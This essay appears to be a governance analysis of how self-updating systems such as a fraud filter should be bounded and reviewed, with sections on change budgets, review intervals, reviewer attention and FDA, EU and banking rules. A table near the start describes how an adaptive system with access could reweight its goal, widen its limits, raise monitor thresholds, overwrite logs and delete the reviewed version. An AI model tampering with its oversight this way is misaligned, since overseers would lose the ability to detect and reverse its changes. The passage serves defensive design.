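An error budget measures harm that users have already suffered, and it refills as old failures drop out of the 30-day window. A change budget measures how far settings have moved from the reviewed version, even if no one has been harmed, so it shouldn't refill with time. A filter that has spent a month at 0.75 is still 0.05 away from the reviewed 0.80. Only a review or moving the setting back can restore the allowance. The fraud filter needs both budgets, because an error budget would leave out honest customers who never complain, and a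 change budget wouldn't detect a rise in fraud while the threshold stays the same.

### Settings the system must not reach

A budget is useless if the system can change it. The same applies to whatever people need to notice a problem and undo it.

| Keep out of reach | What could happen if the fraud filter had access |
|---|---|
| The goal | It lowers the weight on complaints and records an improvement |
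| The change budget | It widens its range on reaching 0.75, or adopts the live version as the new reference |
| The monitor | It raises the alarm threshold after each false alarm until real ones stop too |
| The records | It overwrites old thresholds, so nobody can calculate the path |
| The means of reversal | It deletes the stored reviewed version to save space |

None of this requires intent, because software that tries out changes and keeps whatever raises its score will keep these changes too if they are available and help.

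Ma and Wu built an agent system that can't revise its goal or its evaluation. People also fix the permitted tasks, the computing budget and the conditions for release before a run starts. The software records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the files specifying these limits, and checks it before every stage. The agents can adjust seven numerical settings and switch one self-check on or off, but only by choosing a named change from a list, such as raising the learning rate. Ordinary code written by people sets the size of each change and keeps each setting within its range.

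Adaptation within this boundary was still useful in simulation. All 50 runs with adaptation reached the target, after an average of 103 simulated hours of computing, while none without adaptation reached it within 160 hours. The boundary also rejected all 176 forbidden or malformed outputs that the researchers fed it.

These results show little more than that the software did what its designers specified. The simulation covered one virtual robot folding shirts and used a fixed table of rules in place of a language model. Ma and Wu had calibrated the simulation so that the permitted changes could reach the target. They also compared runs with and without adaptation, not with and without the boundary, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the boundary prevents or how much it reduces performance.

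Each log entry contains the hash of the one before, so an edit to an old entry breaks the chain. All 70 attempts to alter or delete part of the saved files stopped the run. But anyone who can rewrite the whole history can recalculate every hash, so the company should send copies of the log to a machine that the adaptive system can't write to.

If an assistant can edit its own prompt, the rules must also be kept separate from the text it edits, because one paragraph may contain both advice on tone and a rule about refusing dangerous requests. Developers can put the rules in a file that the assistant can read but not change, and let it edit only the rest. A note in the editable part could still contradict a rule, so the stored test cases should include requests that the assistant must refuse. People must be able to change the fixed settings, because a goal that nobody can correct is as dangerous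 as one that the system can rewrite, particularly when the goal is only a proxy for what people want.

### Situations the stored cases miss

Measuring change on stored cases covers only situations somebody has already met. If the filter makes the same decisions as before on all 10,000 old payments, it may still treat a new kind of payment quite differently. Even for familiar payments, a sample gives only limited assurance. If the decision changes on none of 1,000 randomly chosen payments, it could still change on about 0.3% of all such payments.

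The company still needs the fixed set, because differences on unchanged cases can come only from the system. It can also run the live and reviewed versions on a second set of recent payments. This comparison needs no labels either, so it can include payments that arrived this morning. Shenfeld and colleagues offer some support for this approach. They found that divergence on the new task alone predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere, which is useful because a model's earlier abilities are too numerous to test one by one. Neither set will reveal a change that affects only situations absent from both, so reviewers should also write their own cases, and the company should keep all of these cases out of training.

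### When honest tracking uses up the budget

Correct updates also count against the budget. If the fraud rate doubles, for example, the threshold should fall from 0.80 to about 0.67, but a budget of 0.05 stops it at 0.75. At that threshold the filter blocks only payments with a true fraud probability of at least 0.86, so it lets through some that the reviewers meant to block.

There is good reason to count even correct updates against the budget. The budget measures how far the system has moved from the version that reviewers examined, and their evidence becomes less relevant as that distance grows, whatever the cause. The filter's labels also arrive late and some are missing, so they can't prove that its updates are correct. Reviewers should hear about a doubling of fraud in any case.

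Still, a company can avoid using its budget on changes it has already thought through. Reviewers could approve a December version in advance and measure distance from it during that month. They could also approve the rule "block at a true probability of 0.80" and measure departures from the rule instead of from the threshold. Moving the threshold to 0.67 after the fraud rate really doubled would then use none of the budget. But if the filter overestimated the fraud rate, it could also block many more honest customers without using any of the budget. Staff would have to check the estimate by hand, and the threshold would still need an outer limit, such as 0.65, that applies whatever the estimate is.

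## Choosing the interval between reviews

A filter needs a review when it has used up its change budget, but if it stays within the budget, it could run for years without one. In that time, fraud could change, or a threshold that reviewers approved could start rejecting honest customers. The company therefore also needs a *review interval*, the time or amount of change it allows between reviews.

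### Two costs to balance

The best interval minimises the combined cost of the reviews and of the errors that build up between them.

Let x be the distance between the live threshold and the best one. Small errors near the best threshold do little harm, so the weekly loss is roughly kx², where k converts squared error into money. Suppose each review finds the error and removes it, and x then wanders at random, with a variance that grows by q a week. After s weeks the expected loss is kqs a week, which averages kqh/2 over an interval of h weeks. If a review costs c, the total weekly cost is

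c/h + kqh/2.

This is lowest when a slightly longer interval would save as much on reviews as it adds in losses, which happens at

h = √(2c/(kq)).

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) derives this formula for companies that evaluate AI agents already in use. If a review costs $4,000 in staff time and the expected weekly loss rises by $500 each week after a review, c is 4,000, kq is 500, and the best interval is √16, or four weeks.

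Their paper covers only random movement, but the same reasoning extends to a system that moves steadily in one direction at speed v, like the filter that crept down to 0.65. Its error after s weeks is vs, so the weekly loss is kv²s² and averages kv²h²/3 over the interval. Minimising c/h + kv²h²/3 gives

h = ∛(3c/(2kv²)).

With c at $4,000 and kv² at $93.75, the best interval is also four weeks. If a review costs eight times as much, the best interval rises to 11.3 weeks under random movement but only to 8 weeks under steady movement, because steady errors do increasing damage as they continue.

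| Weeks between reviews | Weekly cost, random movement | Weekly cost, steady movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $2,125 |
| 4 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 8 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 12 | $3,333 | $4,833 |

The interval doesn't need to be exact. Under random movement, halving or doubling it adds 25% to the cost. Under steady movement, halving it adds 42% and doubling it adds 67%, so a company that doesn't know which pattern it faces should choose the shorter interval. Past reviews can help tell the patterns apart. When the time period doubles, the average squared change doubles if the movement is random and quadruples if it is steady, although seeing the difference takes many reviews.

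The loss weight k grows with the number of payments, so if a company's payments double, its best interval under random movement falls from four weeks to 2.8. Imprecise reviews also shorten the interval slightly. If a small sample makes a review's result as uncertain as two weeks of movement would, Zhang and Esposito's full formula gives 3.7 weeks instead of four.

Under random movement, each week of delay between the payments reviewers examine and their decision adds kq, or $500, to the weekly cost, whatever the interval between reviews. Labels that take ten days to arrive therefore cost about $710 a week, which faster labels can save but more frequent reviews can't.

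Even at the best interval, reviews and undetected errors cost $2,000 a week. A filter that adapts between reviews must therefore earn at least $2,000 a week more than a locked filter earns after its own review and error costs. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about production processes. In its example, when inspections cost money and the only available intervals are much too short or much too long, the best policy is not to start the process.

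### Control charts and sudden faults

This way of setting an interval comes from factories. Every few hours, a worker measures a few items and plots their average on a control chart. If a point falls outside the chart's limits, staff look for a fault. In *The economic design of X̄ chart used to maintain current control of a process* (1956), Duncan worked out the sample size, interval and limits that roughly maximize income when the process is subject to random shifts.

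Singh and Khanday (2016), in *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*, restate his model. Suppose faults occur at a rate of η a week, each costs M a week until someone finds it, and every inspection finds any fault without false alarms. Duncan's interval is then

h = √(2c/(ηM)).

This is the square-root formula again, with ηM in place of kq. If a filter develops one serious fault every 20 weeks, and each fault costs $10,000 a week, then ηM is $500 and the filter needs a review every four weeks. So the formula works for systems that jump as well as systems that wander.

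The fuller version allows for mistakes by the inspectors:

h = √[(c + αT) / (ηM(1/P − 1/2))].

P is the chance that a review finds an existing fault, α is the chance that it raises a false alarm, and T is the cost of investigating that alarm. The four-week interval falls to 2.3 weeks if reviewers find only half of the faults, and rises to 4.5 weeks if one review in ten leads to a $10,000 investigation of a false alarm.

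The formula treats each review as an independent chance to find the fault. If the reviewers have a blind spot, it overestimates how likely they are to find it. For example, if they never look at blocked payments, they will miss the same problem every month, and reviewing weekly instead would not help.

The interval between reviews can change over time. *Determining the Most Appropriate Sampling Interval for a Shewhart X-Chart* (1986) uses Duncan's model to adjust the interval when faults become more or less common. The interval shrinks with the square root of the fault rate, so four times as many faults call for reviews twice as often. *An economic evaluation of variable sampling interval Shewhart control charts for means* (1987) models charts where the latest result determines how long to wait before the next sample. A payments company could bring its next review forward after finding something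 worrying.

### How long an evaluation stays useful

Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. The researchers averaged each interview's scores on nine aspects, such as pauses, interruptions and sound quality, into one index. After adjustment for differences between reviewers, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

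The researchers then estimated how much the agent's quality moved for reasons not found in the firm's records. With the three software releases set aside, the index still moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week. The variances of random weekly movements add up, so five weeks give a variance of 5 × 0.086², or 0.037. Adding the small uncertainty left over from the last batch brings the total to 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.20. The largest change they saw around any release was also 0.20, so after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened.

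That figure is very imprecise. The 95% range for weekly movement runs from 0.041 to 0.180, which puts the limit anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the movement came from one jump in late May, seven weeks after the previous release. When the researchers set that jump aside as well, their estimate of the remaining movement fell to zero, although the data were still consistent with a rate of up to 0.151 a week.

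The jump may have come from an unlogged configuration change, an unannounced update by the company that supplies the underlying model, or a change in who was being interviewed. The firm's change log would not have revealed any of these, which is good evidence that a company can't rely on its own records to decide when a review is due. But one unexplained jump at one firm can't support a general rule of five weeks. It is also weak evidence about self-updating systems, because engineers made all the recorded changes to Zara, and software that changes its own settings every night could change much faster.

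This preliminary working paper dates from October 2026, and micro1's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026) lists Esposito as the firm's chief economist. However, not all of the paper's results are favorable to the firm. The share of interviews with a critical failure, such as audio and video falling badly out of sync, rose from 2.8% to 6.3% before it fell to 2.5%.

Zhang and Esposito calculated no best interval for micro1, because they didn't know the full cost of a batch or the loss from poor interviews. The formula can be run backwards instead. Reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. A fortnightly review is the best choice if kq equals 2c/h², which is $1,800. At 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, that means the expected loss grows by two to six cents per interview with each week that passes without a review. A manager can judge whether that is plausible more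 easily than choose a value for k. (The true threshold is higher, since $3,600 leaves out the time engineers spend on the findings.)

Uncertainty about q also affects the interval less than the five-week limit. If the best interval were four weeks at the estimated rate of movement, it would be 1.9 weeks at the top of the range and 8.4 weeks at the bottom. The interval therefore varies by a factor of about four across the range, compared with about twenty for the limit.

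### Reviewers differ too

In May a second regular reviewer joined the first in scoring Zara's interviews. On the same batches, his scores on the index averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's, a gap larger than the agent's whole improvement over five months.

By the batch of 10 August he was scoring 43% of the interviews, which pulled the average down by 0.34. The raw average had risen only 0.13 since early May, while the adjusted score had risen 0.48. The raw scores showed almost no trend over the whole period, so a manager who relied on them would have concluded that the engineers' work had achieved nothing.

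A single correction for strictness would not fix this. The new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter about delays before the agent answered, but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation. He was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them less often than she did in the same batches. The gap also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90.

The remedy is to give some cases in every batch to two reviewers and to keep at least one reviewer from batch to batch. The two reviewers' scores on the shared cases show how much they differ, and the continuing reviewer's scores across batches show how much the system has changed. Zhang and Esposito add that the same applies to a language model used as a judge, and that each new version should count as a new reviewer. If the head of fraud operations leaves the payments company, the successor and a colleague who stays should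 judge the same hundred blocked payments before anyone compares this year's review with last year's.

### Calendar, alarm or both

A company can hold reviews on fixed dates, or whenever an alarm sounds or the system uses up its budget. In theory the second policy achieves more with the same number of reviews. Luo, Ephremides and Pappas (2026), in *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information*, study when a sensor should report on a randomly moving quantity. They cite earlier work showing that a sensor that reports whenever the quantity has moved by a set amount can do better than one that reports at fixed times, even if both report equally often on average.

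For the random movement described above, the average squared error between reviews is a third as large, at qh/6 instead of qh/2. With the same costs as before, the company would hold a review about every seven weeks on average, and its total cost would fall from $2,000 to $1,155 a week.

This saving depends on the monitor measuring x continuously and without error. If it did, reviewers would have little left to find out. Luo and colleagues also assume a perfect link between sensor and receiver, so a period without reports proves that the quantity has stayed within its limits. At a payments company, the absence of an alarm may mean that nothing is wrong, that the monitor has broken, or that it doesn't measure what went wrong.

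Suppose the company reviews its filter every 28 days, and a fault begins two days after a review. The table shows how long each fault lasts before a review starts. It uses the earlier figure of 17 days for a fraud-loss alarm at 500 payments a day.

| Fault | Calendar only | Alarm or spent budget only |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud doubles | 26 days | 17 days |
| Threshold falls by 0.005 a night, with a budget of 0.05 | 26 days | 10 days |
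| Filter wrongly blocks one type of honest payment | 26 days | No limit |

If reviews happen only on fixed dates, a fault that starts just after one runs for nearly the whole interval, even when the evidence is already on the dashboard. Relying only on triggers can let a fault continue indefinitely if no trigger measures it. Using both gives the shorter time in each row. The scheduled review also lets staff check that the alarm still works, for example by feeding it a made-up rise in fraud.

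Control engineers use the same combination. In *Formal Analysis of the Sampling Behaviour of Stochastic Event-Triggered Control* (2022), the controller takes a new measurement when a trigger condition holds or when a maximum time has passed, and either event restarts the clock. A company, however, should restart its clock only after a full review, because staff who respond to an alarm by investigating one pattern of fraud learn nothing about the customers the filter wrongly blocks.

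Luo and colleagues propose a stricter trigger, where the sensor reports only when the quantity goes well beyond every value it has reported before. If the quantity moves randomly, reports become steadily rarer, and a period four times as long produces only about twice as many. A company would do something similar if it exempted from review any threshold that reviewers had ever approved. This would save many reviews, but a threshold of 0.75 that suited the fraud in March may no longer be suitable in November.

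### What reviewers can change and what they notice

Zhang and Esposito prove in their model that a review has no value when nobody can make repairs or when repairs follow a schedule fixed in advance, because its findings can't change anything. They also show that the value of a review does not always rise with the capacity to make repairs. In their example, a system has one of two equally likely faults. Leaving the fault unrepaired causes a loss of 10, and each repair adds a loss of 1.

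| Repairs the company can make | Expected gain without review | Expected gain with review | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The review is most valuable when the company can make only one repair, because it prevents the company from choosing the wrong one. If the company could make two repairs, it could fix both problems.

At micro1, reviews produced findings every two weeks, but the firm changed the live agent only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm found problems faster than it fixed them, although it may just prefer to bundle its changes. If repairs are the bottleneck, spending on faster releases will help more than spending on more reviews. It is also unclear how much the reviews contributed to the agent's improvement, because no entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding and the firm had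 no unevaluated copy of the agent for comparison.

Reviewers also need the power to enforce their decisions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the action, from an effective gate, which stops it. If the fraud filter's reviewers must ask another team to restore the setting to 0.80, and that team has a three-week queue, their monthly review is only advisory during those three weeks because the rejected setting stays in use.

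Reviewers' attention is limited as well. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

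Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

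These figures come from Anthropic, whose product they favour. The testers had less to lose than real developers because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, and people who click through requests quickly may be over-represented in the long sessions. But the drop is large, and it fits how users behave outside the experiment. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or turned off requests for shell commands.

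A permission request takes seconds and a review may take days, so the percentages don't carry over. But if frequent reviews cause even some of the same inattention, holding more of them can slow detection. In Duncan's model, a fault lasts h(1/P − 1/2) weeks on average before a review catches it, where h is the number of weeks between reviews and P is the chance that a review catches the fault. If each review catches 80% of faults when a team meets every four weeks but only 20% when it meets every week, faults last an average of 3 weeks on the four-week schedule and 4.5 weeks on the weekly one.

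| Reviews | Faults caught at each | Average time until caught | Weekly cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 80% | 3 weeks | $1,000 |
| Every week | 20% | 4.5 weeks | $4,000 |

The weekly reviews cost four times as much and find faults later.

People seem to push back more when they face fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably a matter of taste more than careful checking, and Anthropic didn't test whether users caught dangerous plans. Still, it makes sense to leave nightly updates to the automatic test and ask reviewers about the filter's overall direction, such as whether it should keep blocking more foreign payments.

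A company can measure its reviewers' attention by planting known faults, much as Anthropic did. If the reviewers catch 16 of 20, the estimate of P is 80%, but the true figure could be between about 56% and 94%. Planted faults would also reveal a loss of skill, which is a reasonable worry if reviewers spend years approving the software's thresholds without setting any themselves.

### What a review should compare

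Reviewers should compare the live system with both the last reviewed version and the original. The first comparison shows which recent updates to keep or reverse. The second guards against bio-creep, in which small losses add up. This can happen over a series of reviews just as it can over a series of automatic tests.

Old review scores are a poor basis for this comparison because the reviewers may have changed as much as the system. It is better to run the original, the last reviewed version and the live version on the same recent payments, and have the same people judge all three without knowing which version made which decision. A strict reviewer will then be equally strict with each. Most payments need no attention because all three versions will make the same decision. If the decisions differ on 40 payments out of 10,000, staff can telephone those 40 customers.

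The original version will eventually do worse than the live one because fraud changes. Reviewers can then adopt a newer version as the long-term reference, but they should do so openly and record why. If every review automatically updates the reference, the comparison will miss changes that build up gradually over several reviews.

An overall score isn't enough for any of these comparisons, because it can improve while critical failures become more common. After micro1's release in April, Zara's index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the share of interviews with a critical failure also rose, by 4.7 percentage points.

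Even a detailed checklist can miss a problem. In early summer, reviewers' overall impression of a test version of Zara fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine separate scores on the checklist barely moved. The checklist had no item for whatever had gone wrong. Reviewers therefore need a place to record a general judgment, and someone has to investigate when it conflicts with the scores.

They should also look at evidence from outside the review. At micro1, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is consistent with the rise in the adjusted scores. Complaints are an incomplete measure, as they are for the fraud filter, but they don't depend on how strict the reviewers are.

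## What current rules allow without a new review

Most rules on how far a system may change before its next review cover medical devices, bank capital models and large AI models, not fraud filters. Depending on the rule, the trigger for a review may be the kind of change, its size, the total of many changes, or the time since the last review. If a fraud filter's setting moves from 0.80 to 0.65 in thirty small steps, a rule that applies only to single changes may never trigger a review.

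### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer that needs to change a device already on sale generally has to make another submission. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission.

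FDA reissued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, with the same three parts as the December 2024 text. The table shows what each part might contain for the fraud filter. This example is hypothetical because FDA has no authority over payments.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | What the payments company might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Software may set the threshold anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85, once a night |
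| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and release procedures | Replay labelled payments, and reject any threshold that fails |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Lower thresholds stop more fraud but block more honest customers |

The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers must follow their authorised plans. A manufacturer that doesn't can face seizure of its devices or a court injunction.

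Whether a change requires a new submission depends mainly on the kind of change. FDA recommends that the plan list a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. In one hypothetical FDA example, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model also predicts instability before it begins. It is no worse at its original task, but the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise the new ability because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

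The manufacturer must also make an approved change in the way its plan specifies. In another example, a plan allows retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer can't use the reference standard it had specified (the method that establishes the right answer), so it substitutes another. It then needs a new submission, even though FDA had already approved the change. If the fraud filter had such a plan, the company couldn't switch from chargebacks to staff verdicts as its evidence of fraud and keep updating without a new review, even if the threshold stayed within its range.

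FDA expects that changes to the plan itself will generally also need a new submission, so the filter's software couldn't widen its own range when it reached 0.75.

### How devices may update themselves

FDA says it will consider plans with automatic updates, including continuous ones, although it regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates" but specifies no maximum range or rate. *Marketing Submission Recommendations* therefore leaves how wide the fraud filter's range can be open to negotiation. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the December 2024 text, staff strongly encouraged manufacturers planning automatic updates to consult the agency before submitting anything.

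*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give blanket permission for a model to learn autonomously or be replaced without restriction. The paperwork also discourages frequent updates, because FDA recommends that a device's labelling describe the changes made so far, the data behind them and the device's current performance. A filter that changed every night could need 365 labelling revisions a year, unless the company and FDA agreed on a simpler way to inform users.

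Few AI devices have an authorised predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 43 of them, or 5.4%, had one. The researchers think there are still unidentified barriers to using these plans. Their count doesn't separate devices that update themselves from those that engineers update, so it can't show whether any authorised device adapts continuously.

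Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's developers retrained the locked model under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. They did not use any patient's data for both training and testing. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and its results for subgroups of patients could not be significantly worse than the previous version's. This is a good example of such a plan working as intended, but because the developers made the update themselves, it provides little evidence about software that changes itself while doctors are using it.

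### Which version a device must match

FDA's guidance comes closer than most rules to dealing with compounding because it recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the last modified version. In the intensive care example, the device's sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original's, however many times the manufacturer retrains it.

Like any comparison with the first version, this limits the total loss but doesn't protect later improvements. Comparing the update with the last version would show if an improvement had been lost, but would stop the update only if the plan set a pass mark for that comparison.

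The Fibresolve protocol has a different gap. It requires overall performance to meet the original targets but compares subgroup performance with the previous version's. This makes no difference for the first update, because the previous version is the original. But if the developers used the same protocol for ten updates and allowed a two-point loss each time, sensitivity for a small subgroup could fall by 20 points while the overall figure stayed on target.

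The impact assessment also has to cover the combined effect of all the planned modifications. This is useful when a plan contains three different changes that might interfere with one another, but less so for the fraud filter, whose plan would contain one kind of change that the software repeats every night. The assessment could examine the effect of reaching 0.75, but it couldn't predict the sequence of changes leading there or how fraudsters would respond to them. The assessment is also hard for outsiders to check. In Dabek's study, only 72% of the 43 authorised plans had a publicly reported impact assessment, so about 12 did not.

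If an update fails its test, FDA requires the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something outside the plan. This is reasonable when a server has crashed during the test, but retesting also makes it more likely that an unacceptable update will pass by luck. If such an update has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests. A company that adopts this rule should therefore have someone other than the update's developers decide whether a failure qualifies for a retest.

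Small losses can also compound across manufacturers. Many devices reach the US market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. This prevents losses in one product from becoming the standard for the next.

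The reference can still change when the updated device goes through a later submission. FDA then wants to know how the device performs now, but it does not intend to re-examine whether each change made under the plan was adequate. Once cleared, the updated version can become the reference for new devices. FDA can therefore catch an accumulated loss in performance during this later review, but only if the submission also shows how the original version would perform on current patients.

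### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar but less detailed approach. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to undergo a *conformity assessment*, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before sale. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

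Whether a change requires that new assessment therefore depends on the kind of change and its consequences. The Act sets no numerical threshold for the size of a modification and no limit on how many updates a provider may make. It does limit how long certificates last. Notified bodies issue these certificates when they, rather than the provider, carry out the assessment. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products that have their own safety laws and four years for other high-risk systems, and the body can extend it after a re-assessment.

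Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance in advance and recorded both in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be, and treats FDA's plans as the most developed model for it. Descriptions could therefore differ widely in detail. An assessor can check whether a system complies with "The threshold may vary from 0.75 to 0.85, with at most 5% more honest customers blocked." A description such as "The system adapts to changing fraud" leaves almost nothing to check, since it would cover a threshold of 0.50.

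The EU's rules for medical devices have no direct equivalent of substantial modification, so makers of AI medical devices may have to judge the same update by two different standards.

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This applies whether or not any update is a substantial modification. The fraud filter creates this risk because the payments it blocks never receive labels. An obvious way to comply would be to let through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block.

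However, these provisions would not bind the company, because its filter would not count as a high-risk system. The Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The company could still apply the provisions voluntarily.

High-risk systems also have more time to comply than the original Act allowed. The amended duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

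### Why an agent's learning is hard to classify

Suppose a recruitment agent reads applications, ranks candidates and keeps notes on past hires. After six months it stores a note that people from a certain employer tend to leave quickly, and it starts ranking applicants from that employer lower. The model and the written instructions haven't changed. The provider could argue that the agent is working as assessed, because keeping notes was always part of the design, while a rejected candidate could argue that it now applies a criterion nobody assessed.

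Both arguments are plausible because the provider foresaw the mechanism but not the result. The exception in Article 43(4) covers changes to both the system and its performance. A provider can determine in advance that an agent will store up to 1,000 notes, but it can't easily determine how they will affect the ranking of candidates. It is also unclear when to ask whether a modification has occurred, since each note may have a negligible effect while 200 together change many decisions.

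The same learning can also create different duties depending on where the agent works. Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk, but a customer service agent becomes high-risk only if it contributes to decisions about matters such as credit or insurance. If a customer service agent learns from experience to handle loan questions by judging who is likely to repay, the change in its purpose matters more than how many notes it has stored, and a provider that monitors only accuracy could miss that change.

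Many agents also depend on another company's model, which the Act regulates separately. If the model's supplier releases a new version, the agent's behaviour may change even though its provider has changed nothing. The provider therefore needs to test the whole agent after such a release, as it would after its own updates.

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. According to Nannini's group, the EU's AI Office had published nothing specific to agents or to changes in their behaviour during use by early 2026, and its help desk called its thinking on agents "only preliminary". European standards bodies aimed to finish the supporting technical standards in the last quarter of 2026, but most were still confidential drafts at the start of the year.

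Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is their reading of the law, not a court ruling, and it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". A provider would be in a much stronger position if its agent logged every note and the provider regularly compared the agent with the reviewed version on the same cases. The provider could then at least show when the ranking changed and which notes existed at the time.

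### Numerical thresholds for bank models

EU banking law takes the opposite approach and quantifies the size of a change. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and the result helps determine how much capital they must hold. A lower risk estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so supervisors have reason to examine model changes that reduce the estimate.

Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorted changes to credit-risk models by their effect on *risk-weighted exposure*, the total of a bank's loans after adjustment for risk. These are the thresholds in the 2014 text:

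| Effect of the change | What the bank had to do |
|---|---|
| Lowers the bank's total credit-risk exposure by 1.5% or more | Get the supervisor's permission first |
| Lowers the exposure covered by the model by 15% or more | Get the supervisor's permission first |
| Lowers the exposure covered by the model by 5% or more, but less than the limits above | Notify the supervisor first |
| Has a smaller effect | Report it afterwards |

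Some kinds of change, such as a new definition of default, could need permission or advance notice regardless of their numerical effect. The regulation also prohibited banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones.

That ban stops deliberate evasion but does not necessarily stop small changes from adding up. Suppose a bank has a model covering €1 billion of risk-weighted exposure and recalibrates it four times, each time for a good reason and each time lowering the figure by 4%. No single change reaches the 5% threshold for advance notice. Together they lower the figure by 15.1%, to €849 million, and a single change of that size would have required permission. At a capital requirement of 8%, the bank now needs €68 million of capital instead of €80 million. A supervisor who reads the reports afterwards can add up the changes, but by then the new model is already in use.

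Whether the four changes count as one depends on whether the bank was carrying out a single plan. This is hard to determine with people and may be impossible with software that adjusts itself every night, because nobody decided on the large change that the small ones add up to. A rule for adaptive systems would do better to measure the total change since the last approval than to check whether one large change was split into smaller ones.

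The thresholds also apply only to changes that lower the bank's capital requirement. A change that made the loans look 20% riskier would not have crossed any of them, because it would only have raised the requirement. This makes sense when the regulator is worried about too little capital, but the fraud filter can do harm by being too strict or too lenient, so the company would need a limit in each direction.

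In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance that called for US banks to validate material changes to their models and to review every model at least once a year. An annual review catches accumulated change that no single update would reveal, if the reviewers compare the live model with the one they last approved. But a model that updates every night will have updated 365 times between annual reviews.

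The EU rules wouldn't apply to the filter, because blocking payments has no direct role in calculating a bank's capital. The US guidance covered a broader range of models, including some that detect fraud, but it was for banks. A payments company outside its scope could use either approach.

### Retesting large AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models have used another measure of size, *effective compute*, in their voluntary safety policies. It combines the amount of calculation used to train a model with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. Developers can estimate it before they know what a new model can do, so it is a practical trigger for tests of dangerous capabilities.

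| Early policy | Retest after this increase in effective compute | Or after this much time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times, in areas relevant to the risks | 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |

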